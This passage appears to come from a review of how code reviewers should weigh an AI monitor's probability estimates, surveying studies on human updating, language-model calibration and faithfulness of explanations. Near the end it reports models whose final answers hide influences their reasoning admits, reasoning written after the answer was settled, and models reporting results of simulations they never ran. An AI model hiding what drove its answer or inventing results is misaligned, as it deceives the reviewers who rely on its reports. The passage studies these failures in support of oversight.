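Kovach and colleagues measured how much of the predictable variation in people's changes each rule captured. The distorted Bayes' rule captured 42%. Weighted inertial updating captured 91% with one adjustable number, and the contraction rule needed four to capture the same share. These figures are averages, and when the researchers sorted individuals into two types, about a third fitted the distorted Bayes' rule better than the more flexible inertial rule.

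If code reviewers read a flag as "more likely faulty than not", the basic inertial rule would raise a reviewer's estimated probability of a fault from 1% to 28%, when the correct figure is 15.4%. It would raise a starting estimate of 30% to only 41%, when the correct figure is 88.5%. The flag would therefore sway reviewers too much in parts of the codebase where faults are rare and too little where they are common. However, these participants were guessing ages from photographs, which is very different from reviewing code, and they had no training and spent about seven seconds on each face.

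### What radiologists did with a second reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to examine chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities for various conditions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the clinical histories. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example patients with its output and answered questions about the instructions.

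The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved towards those probabilities. Highly confident predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. Seeing the AI's predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were confident. Showing radiologists the clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so they could make good use of information that the AI lacked.

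Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained these results. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although they and the AI examined the same X-ray. This is correlation neglect, for which the researchers use the broader term "signal dependence neglect".

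These mistakes don't cancel out, even though one makes the AI count for too little and the other makes it count for too much. In the missing input check example, suppose a reviewer at 15.4% always gives the monitor half its proper weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of 18 instead of by 18. The reviewer ends up at 44%. The right answer is 15% if the monitor saw the same missing check and 77% if it used unrelated evidence, so the reviewer is far off in both cases.

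The mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only underweight the AI still make better diagnoses with it than without it, but people who ignore the overlap can do worse with the AI than alone. In the skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, many participants gave up a correct diagnosis after a confident AI disagreed.

To test how individual radiologists updated their opinions, the researchers needed each one's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. One group saw every patient four times, at least two weeks apart, to make them unlikely to remember the AI's earlier output. Another group gave an opinion before seeing the AI's probabilities.

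Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the average judgement of five chest specialists. This measure of accuracy has a weakness, because a radiologist who spotted something the five had missed would have scored lower.

For most patients in the study, it worked best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone, rather than show the AI's probabilities to the radiologist. Many more patients would benefit from showing them if radiologists correctly combined the AI's probabilities with their own judgement.

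The two experiments are in some tension. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the radiologists' data and found signs of the pattern from their own experiment, in which people changed their answers more when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. Moving away from a firm opinion was probably wise for people guessing ages, whose firm opinions were often wrong, but it could lead to mistakes for a radiologist whose confidence comes from years of practice. A team could find out which group its reviewers resemble by checking how often they are right when they are sure.

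### When an informative warning makes decisions worse

In statistics, extra information can't hurt someone who uses it properly, because they can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically how extra information can hurt someone who neglects correlation.

In the code-review example, suppose a reviewer notices an unusual feature that is three times as common among faulty changes, which raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 2.9%. An investigation is worthwhile only above 5%, so the reviewer rightly lets the change pass. Now suppose the monitor also reacts strongly to this feature. Among changes that have it, the monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones. A flag on one of these changes therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability to 4.3%, so the reviewer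 should still let the change pass.

A reviewer who uses the monitor's overall likelihood ratio of 18 will instead estimate a probability of 35% and investigate. A hundred such investigations take 100 hours and save about 87 hours. For changes with this feature, the team would do better if the reviewer never saw the flag, although the monitor may be very useful for other changes.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the cost of the person's mistakes in using it. In the example, the flag adds nothing of value for these changes because it never alters the right decision, while the mistakes waste 13 hours for every hundred flags. The balance depends on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows:

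| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
| Intermediate | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
| High | Person alone does best | Person alone or AI alone does best | AI alone does best |

In their model, making the AI more capable leaves the overlap roughly unchanged if the AI still draws on the same pool of information. This suggests that a team may gain more from giving the monitor different evidence, such as test results the reviewer hasn't seen, than from buying a better monitor that reads the same code.

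The last column assumes that the AI keeps improving while people never get better at using it. Amin and colleagues conclude that training people matters. The model also counts only losses from bad decisions, so it can't show whether a person should stay in charge for legal or other reasons.

### Learning how far to trust the monitor

Reviewers also form an opinion of the monitor itself, which affects how much weight they give its warnings. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires, another instance of conservatism.

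In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) later found that this average combined two kinds of response. After feedback, 67% of the estimates didn't change, while the rest moved at about 95% of the Bayesian rate. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone has learned nothing, since people may round their answers or not bother to move the slider for a small change.

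People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. Those who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next about three or four points higher. A reviewer who has seen a monitor do well at finding security holes may therefore trust it too much on data-loss bugs. Showing a separate track record for each type of fault could help, but this experiment didn't test that.

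### Which number should the reviewer start from?

A designer has to decide who combines the AI's probability with the reviewer's judgement. If the screen shows only the monitor's likelihood ratio, reviewers can apply it to their own prior, but few people did this correctly in the forensic experiments. The ratio is also wrong for reviewers who have already counted some of the same evidence in their prior.

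If the screen shows the monitor's posterior, reviewers with nothing to add don't have to do any arithmetic. A reviewer who has other information needs to know which base rate and evidence the monitor used. The screen could show both in a line such as "15%, starting from 1% and based on the missing input check", so that the reviewer knows not to count the missing check again.

The remaining option is to ask for the reviewer's judgement and let a computer combine it with the monitor's evidence. Ward Edwards, who ran the poker-chip experiments, proposed something like this in the 1960s. He thought people were reasonably good at judging single pieces of evidence but bad at combining them. In his "probabilistic information processing system", people estimated a likelihood ratio for each incoming report, and a computer multiplied the ratios using Bayes' rule.

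In 1968, Edwards and three colleagues used a simulated military crisis to compare the scheme with arrangements in which people combined the reports in their heads. When the computer gave odds of 99 to 1 (99%), the best of the other arrangements gave only about 4.5 to 1 (82%) on the same evidence. More extreme odds are better only if the individual judgements are sound and the reports are independent. If two reports describe the same event, the computer still multiplies them as if they described separate events, so Edwards's scheme can make correlation neglect worse.

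The system could reduce this danger by asking only about changes that the monitor has already flagged, rather than all changes. The reviewer would estimate how many times as common a missing check is among faulty flagged changes as among sound ones. If the missing check caused the flag, the answer should be close to one. The reviewer can answer sensibly only if the screen shows what caused the flag.

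### Asking for the prior first

Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, tested a modern version in which people state a prior and the computer works out the posterior. They recruited 4,800 people online and asked most of them to estimate a percentage, such as the share of residents of American assisted-living centres who have dementia, and to move a slider to show how uncertain they were. Everyone then saw data from a sample and gave a final estimate and range.

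The method treats a person's prior as an imaginary sample. Suppose someone guesses that 10% of residents have dementia, and is about as sure as if they had met ten residents, one of whom had it. Their prior counts as a sample of ten. If a survey then finds 420 cases among 1,000 residents, the computer adds the two samples and gets 421 out of 1,010, or 42%. The survey has much more influence on the result because its sample is a hundred times larger.

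Kim and colleagues compared three groups of people. One group saw only the data and a shaded range for its uncertainty. Another saw a picture of the computed posterior. The third read a comparison such as "Your prior beliefs have 2 times more information than the data" and had to adjust their own estimate.

With a sample of 158, the computed posterior and the written comparison both brought people closer to the Bayesian answer. A randomly chosen person from the computed posterior group was closer than one from the shaded range group 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The written comparison did about as well. With a sample of 5,208, the computed posterior still helped slightly with the dementia question, but the comparison did not. Neither helped with a large poll on abortion, which participants thought somewhat more likely to be manipulated.

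These benefits are small, especially since one group had the right answer on the screen. Most people remained less certain than that answer warranted, perhaps partly because they distrusted the data. Someone who suspects a poll is biased is right not to accept a posterior calculated as if the poll were unbiased.

Asking for the prior may help even without the computation. As a group, people who stated a prior ended up closer to the Bayesian answer than people who did not. Kim and colleagues couldn't check this for each person because they didn't know the second group's priors, so they assigned that group a typical prior. They suggest that thinking about one's own uncertainty prepares a person to think about the uncertainty in the data.

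This technique suits the base rate particularly well, because a base rate is a percentage too. Suppose a reviewer believes that 5% of changes to a certain module are faulty, and their experience counts as 40 changes, 2 of them faulty. An audit of 300 other changes finds 3 faults. The combined base rate is 5 out of 340, or 1.5%, and a flag raises the probability that a change is faulty to 21%. But the audit must cover only changes that the reviewer doesn't remember, or the computer will count some changes twice.

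A team could also measure the overlap instead of asking anyone to judge it. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often a condition was present, given both the radiologist's unaided opinion and the AI's probability. A software team could more simply look up the flagged changes that reviewers had independently given about a 15% chance of being faulty, and calculate what share turned out to be faulty. A share close to 15% would mean the monitor and the reviewers are noticing the same things, and one close to 77% would mean they are noticing different things.

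Reviewers usually see a change only because the monitor has flagged it, so they can't form an independent opinion. To get independent estimates, the team would have to mix some unflagged changes into the queue and hide the flags until reviewers had given their estimates. This would take extra time, but the unflagged changes would also help the team estimate the base rate. Reviewers might also exaggerate their estimates if they knew that a computer would combine them with the monitor's. Agarwal and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to later research.

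### When a simple recommendation works better

If people handle probabilities badly, giving them less detail may lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025) with 150 professionals who approve or process loans. Participants read simplified versions of real applications and earned ten cents for each correct decision to approve or deny. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's score as a probability, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

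The 50% threshold worked best. People who saw it were right four percentage points more often than people who saw the full probability, and six points more often than people without AI advice. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full probability. When participants could choose their display, more than half preferred an above-or-below message or no AI advice.

Dreyfuss and Hoong explain how withholding the exact probability can help. Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of repaying, and the best decision is to approve. A loan officer who gives the AI too little weight might deny the loan because the application looks weak. The message "above 50%" could also mean a score of 95%, so it is stronger evidence than a score of 60% and more likely to persuade the officer to approve. The message is true, but it omits the exact score, which would have led to the wrong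 decision.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In this experiment, wrongly approving and wrongly denying a loan cost participants the same, so the best threshold was close to 50%. For the code monitor, the equivalent threshold is the 5% break-even point. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting a separate threshold for each person would improve accuracy by another 2.5 points, but this figure comes from a statistical model, not a trial.

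People may not follow good advice even when it is presented simply. The participants who guessed ages saw only simple recommendations, yet they were still ten points less accurate than the AI. The conditions of the loan experiment also favoured simple messages, because the loan officers knew nothing useful that the AI had not already taken into account. The bank could have matched the AI's accuracy by following its score every time.

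A reviewer who has extra information needs more detail. The monitor's high-level warnings are right 55% of the time and its low-level warnings 6% of the time. Both figures are above the 5% threshold, so a simple display would show "investigate" for either. If the reviewer knows something about the change that divides the odds of a fault by five, the probability falls to about 20% for a high-level warning and about 1% for a low-level one. The reviewer should then investigate only the high-level warning, but can't tell which it is if the display shows "investigate" for both.

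## Can a language model's account of its own probabilities be shown as it stands?

A team should check a language model's account of its own probabilities before showing it to a reviewer. When a program uses a Bayesian network to explain why a dog's bark makes a cold more likely, it describes a calculation it carried out. A language model can write a prior, some evidence and a posterior without having calculated anything. Recent models do the arithmetic well if they can reason at length first. But they often leave out something that influenced their answers, and readers find long explanations more convincing even when the extra length doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

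Suppose a monitor built on a language model writes this about a code change: "About 1% of changes are faulty. This one removes an input check, which is 18 times as common among faulty changes. The probability of a fault is 60%." A team can test the passage in several ways:

| Test | Question | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | When the monitor writes 60%, is the change faulty about 60% of the time? | Many past cases with known outcomes |
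| Coherence | Do a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 18 give 60%? | Only the text |
| Faithfulness | Did the missing check affect the monitor's answer? | A way to rerun the monitor on altered code |

The passage fails the coherence test, because the stated prior and likelihood ratio give 15.4%. But correcting the figure to 15.4% wouldn't prove that the account was true. A monitor could base its estimate only on the name of the change's author, write 15%, and then add a base rate and a likelihood ratio that fit. If about 15% of such changes were faulty, the estimate would be calibrated and the account coherent, even though the missing check had no effect on the estimate.

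### How often are models right when they claim to be sure?

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model many questions and have it state a probability that each answer is right. They sort the answers into bins by stated probability, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

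*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

In one set of questions, the models had to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true probability comes from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. Across all the life-expectancy questions, average confidence was 53.5% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and their score was 54.2%. Ordinary chat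 models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a score of 52.8%.

Another set more closely resembled a monitor's job. The models saw answers supplied by someone else, about half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. They were overconfident here too, overestimating the probability that the answers were correct. A code monitor with the same tendency would underestimate the chance of a fault.

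Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, did worst, at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

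*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematical proof tasks. Most of the other models were badly overconfident when they reported high confidence, which is when a reviewer would be most likely to trust them.

The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit from the company Toryx, tested several recent models on financial material. On a simple chart-reading quiz, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. When it had to find and combine facts from a folder of documents, it still stated about 98% but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.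 The 82% is approximate, because the document test had only 41 questions and Sánchez found that some of the audit's conclusions depended on how strictly the answers were graded. Still, a team that measured calibration on easy code changes could be badly misled about difficult ones.

Asking a model for a confidence rating can also affect its verdict. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. Older models, such as GPT-4.1, tended to judge less accurately when they also had to state their confidence. The newest flagship models did as well or better, and their verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely.

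### Do the stated numbers fit together?

Coherence is the easiest of these properties to test, because nobody needs to know whether the change was faulty. *BASIL* (2025) describes the usual method. Researchers ask a model for a prior, a posterior, and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. They then calculate the posterior with Bayes' rule and compare it with the model's.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between models' updates and the updates that Bayes' rule requires. Larger and more capable models scored higher. But correlation measures only whether bigger updates occur where they should, so a model whose updates were all half the right size could still have a perfect score.

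Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) set a stricter test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so a model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each model received the prior, the probability of each experimental result given each class, and the results so far. It had to give the posterior for each class, and the researchers compared its answers with the exact values.

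After a few experiments, models that had to answer immediately gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. When the newer models could reason first, they came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

A harder version had no exact formula, so it required a simulation. The models identified this need, but without a way to run code, some described simulations they had not run and reported made-up results. When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior. So a monitor that reports a calculation should be able to run code, and the screen could link to the record of the run.

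Filbry and colleagues also checked whether probabilities for related events fit together. If a model gives a 60% chance that a change is faulty and a 50% chance that it is sound, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for a total of $1.10, knowing that only one will pay out. Researchers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and it is possible only when the probabilities break the basic rules of probability. When Filbry and colleagues asked each question about future events in a separate chat, they found violations in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions together, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the open model Gemma 4. A team should therefore ask for the prior, the evidence and the posterior in one conversation.

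A model's recommendation may also conflict with its probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' decisions fit the probabilities they state. With the costs assumed earlier, an investigation is worthwhile when the probability is above 5%, so a monitor that writes 15% and recommends letting the change through is contradicting itself.

### Do models neglect the base rate?

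Early large models made some of the same mistakes as people. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as humans do.

Later results are better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models ten classic questions about biases in human beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, while the more advanced Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. These results are weak evidence about base rates, though, because the question labelled "base rate neglect" is the Linda problem, which tests whether people wrongly think that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The questions are also so famous that they and their answers may have been in the models' training data.

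*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the posteriors of GPT-4o and a Claude model were fairly close to those implied by each model's own priors and likelihoods. But when the researchers described a person who had used base rates in the same way, the models rated that person as incompetent and immoral. A team that uses a second model to review the monitor's explanations should therefore check that the second model doesn't mark down correct uses of the base rate.

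A model can update correctly and still reach the wrong answer if it starts from a poor prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict flips of biased coins. The models often started with wrong priors, but mostly updated them as Bayes' rule requires when they saw more flips. Describing the coin's bias in words had less effect than showing examples. If monitors behave similarly, a team can't assume that adding "1% of changes are faulty" to the instructions will make the monitor start from 1%.

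### Training a model to update

Researchers have also trained models to update better. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that every traveller wants the cheapest flight. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a Bayesian program that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the program recommends one of three flights, learns which one the traveller prefers, and updates its estimate of how much that traveller cares about price, departure time, duration and stops.

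*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these trained models. The one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, agreed with the program 84% of the time. The one trained on the travellers' true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. Without this training, the model did little better than the 33% expected by chance. The Bayesian program's uncertain guesses apparently taught the model more about updating than the right answers did.

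Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. From the activity of the model that had imitated the program, they could read estimates of the traveller's preferences that resembled the program's. When they altered this activity, the model's recommendations changed somewhat, so the estimates were at least partly responsible for them. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than its own description would be. But this model only recommended flights and didn't explain its probabilities, so we can't tell from this study whether this kind of training makes written accounts more truthful.

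### Did the evidence it names affect the answer?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by putting a hint into a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Reasoning models produce two texts that could mention it, the reasoning they write first and the answer that the user reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a very large difference between them in three models:

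| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These were extreme cases. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also examined models with public weights, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. These figures relied on keywords, and a text can mention a hint without saying that the model followed it. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the final explanation is likely to miss influences that the reasoning mentions.

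Showing the model's reasoning too would help, but the reasoning isn't a complete record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also cites a 2026 study of models' internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

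The exact percentages depend on the grading method. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods to judge whether explanations were faithful. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7% under one and 82.6% under the other, and most of the disagreement was on hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency.

A software team could run a similar test on its own monitor. If the monitor's explanation cites a missing input check, the team can restore the check in a copy of the code and run the monitor again. If the probability is still 60%, the missing check probably didn't move it. The team can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the author's name, to see whether the probability moves. Each version needs several runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the method is more practical for a sample of flags than for every flag in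 the queue.

### What readers make of an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. This internal confidence is different from a percentage a model writes in its text.

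When given ordinary explanations, people who judged answers to multiple-choice questions overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 55% of the time, and participants may have expected the usual success rate.

That can't easily explain why people were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' explanations conveyed very little of the information in their internal probabilities.

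Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was right. On the measure just described, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A monitor that writes a long explanation for every flag may therefore make reviewers more confident in all its flags, including the false ones.

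Hedges had a strong effect. Explanations that began "I am not sure" made people less confident than those that began "I am somewhat sure", which in turn made them less confident than "I am sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after reading different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
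| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 responses. But the gap between 4% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. If reviewers reacted the same way to "I'm not sure, maybe it's faulty", they would ignore nearly all flags with that wording, including those worth investigating.

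Hedges help only if they match the answer's chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of this match by keeping only the ratings in which the wording fit the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A code reviewer who doubts the monitor, by contrast, can open the file and look for the fault.

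### Recompute, replace or label

A display can recompute the posterior from the parts that the model states, which in the example would give 15% instead of 60%. This assumes that the mistake is in the last step. But getting from 1% to 60% takes a total likelihood ratio of about 149, so the monitor may have reacted to something else in the code that it didn't mention. Or its answer may reflect a base rate of about 8% instead of the 1% it wrote. The screen should therefore show that the numbers disagree, and the team should check which figure has predicted faults better in the past.

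A recomputed probability depends only on numbers the reviewer can see and correct. But the 18 may itself be a guess, and correct arithmetic can't fix a bad estimate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that reduces two of the risks. A language model estimates how well each piece of evidence fits each possible outcome without seeing the current probability, so that probability can't influence the estimate. The program then applies Bayes' rule, and can give each piece of evidence less than full weight to keep the result from being too certain.

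The second option is to replace the stated figure with a calibrated one. Suppose the monitor has written about 60% for 200 past changes, and 40 of them were faulty. The next time it writes 60%, the screen can show 20%. This needs records from the same kind of work, but the model's account doesn't have to be coherent or faithful. It also can't distinguish between cases that the model gives the same number. If a monitor wrote 98% for both easy and difficult changes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for charts and documents, the replacement would be an average that fitted neither.

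The explanation next to the number would need to change too. A reviewer who reads "20%" above three paragraphs of argument that the change is almost certainly faulty may believe the argument over the number. One solution is to show the location of the suspected fault and the evidence for it, but leave out the model's conclusion.

The third option is to show the figure unchanged and mark it as unverified. This takes little work, and it suits a new monitor with no track record. But "unverified" doesn't indicate whether the true probability is likely to be higher or lower, and a reviewer who sees it on every flag may stop noticing it. A more specific label, such as "the model's own estimate, which doesn't match its stated evidence", would give the reviewer something to check.

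Of these options, the experiments described here tested only calibrated figures on people. In the skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues, the calibrated percentages came from an image classifier, and they didn't protect participants from bad advice. Steyvers and colleagues found a related result for wording matched to the model's confidence, but they got it by selecting from existing ratings, and nobody in their study used a display that adjusted its wording this way. A direct test would give reviewers the same incoherent accounts with the original figure, a recomputed one or a warning label, and count how many faults they caught and how many sound changes they blocked.

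## Does a display that wins agreement make reviewers more accurate?

A display that wins agreement often makes reviewers more accurate, though they may have learned nothing from it. If the AI is usually right when it and a reviewer disagree, any display that makes the reviewer defer to the AI more often will raise accuracy, even if it gives no clue about which advice is wrong. Older studies, such as Ye and Johnson's with auditors, measured only whether people accepted the advice. Experiments that include wrong advice suggest that explanations tend to make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, and that they add little to the benefit of seeing the AI's answer.

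### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a reviewer and an AI give opposite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The reviewer then sees the AI's answer and can switch.

| How the reviewer treats the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cases ending in agreement | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half of it, regardless of merit | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 50 |
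| Follows 80% of it, regardless of merit | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 | 56 |
| Follows all of it | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Follows 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong | 42 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 54 | 70 |

A display that moved reviewers from the first row to the second would raise agreement by 30 points and accuracy by six, but reviewers would be no better at spotting mistakes. The reviewer in the last row agrees with the AI only slightly more often than the reviewer in the first, but gets 20 more answers right.

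Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general rule for people who can't tell right advice from wrong. If *a* is the AI's own accuracy, then on average:

final accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × share of advice followed

The multiplier 2a − 1 is positive whenever the AI's accuracy, a, is above one half, so following more of its advice raises reviewers' accuracy. But reviewers who follow advice blindly can't expect to be more accurate than the AI alone.

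The acceptance rate also doesn't determine accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two displays for such an AI that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow 90% of the advice, and all the advice they reject is right. With the second, they follow only 30%, all of it right. A team would rate the displays equally if it measured only accuracy, but would prefer the first if it measured only acceptance.

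Acceptance matters when the AI is very accurate. If it is right 90% of the time, people who follow less than 80% of its advice will do worse than the AI, because they reject more than 20 recommendations in every hundred and at most ten of those rejections can be correct.

### The INSITE trial

Suermondt and Cooper's *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, from the early 1990s, describes a trial that measured people's diagnoses as well as their opinions. The trial used ALARM, a 37-variable Bayesian network that interprets readings from an anaesthetist's monitors during surgery. A second program, INSITE, explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings had raised or lowered a probability, which mattered most, and the path by which each one affected it.

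Thirteen trainees (six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students) each worked through ten written cases. For each case, they listed the possible diagnoses and their next step, consulted ALARM, and then answered again. Every trainee had INSITE's explanations for half of the cases, which gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

| Result after using the computer | Without explanations | With explanations | Reported p-value |
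|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 | none given |
| Confidence rose, as rated by an anaesthesiologist | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| Confidence rose, by the trainee's choice of next step | 20 | 24 | not significant |
| Trainee rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
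| Trainee rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

The explanations mainly kept trainees from making new mistakes and did little to correct those they had already made. Without explanations, ALARM's probabilities may have confused some trainees, because a correct update can look strange to someone who doesn't know what caused it.

The p-values overstate the evidence for these results. The p-value of 0.03 for new wrong diagnoses matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06. All the tests treat the 130 assessments as independent, though they came from only 13 people. The gain in confidence depends on one anaesthesiologist's reading of the trainees' plans, and the trainees' own choices of next step showed no clear difference.

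Trainees who saw explanations were also more critical of ALARM, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to it. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.10 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. They think the explanations made trainees more critical by showing how many possibilities the network left out.

The main limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper used only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, to avoid misleading the trainees. They acknowledge that better performance therefore meant closer agreement with the computer. Trainees would have added fewer wrong diagnoses whether they understood the evidence or just trusted the program more. Their first question for future research is whether explaining a misleading conclusion would create false confidence or help people reject it. The cases were written descriptions, so including a few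 that ALARM got wrong would have put no patient at risk.

### When the advice is wrong

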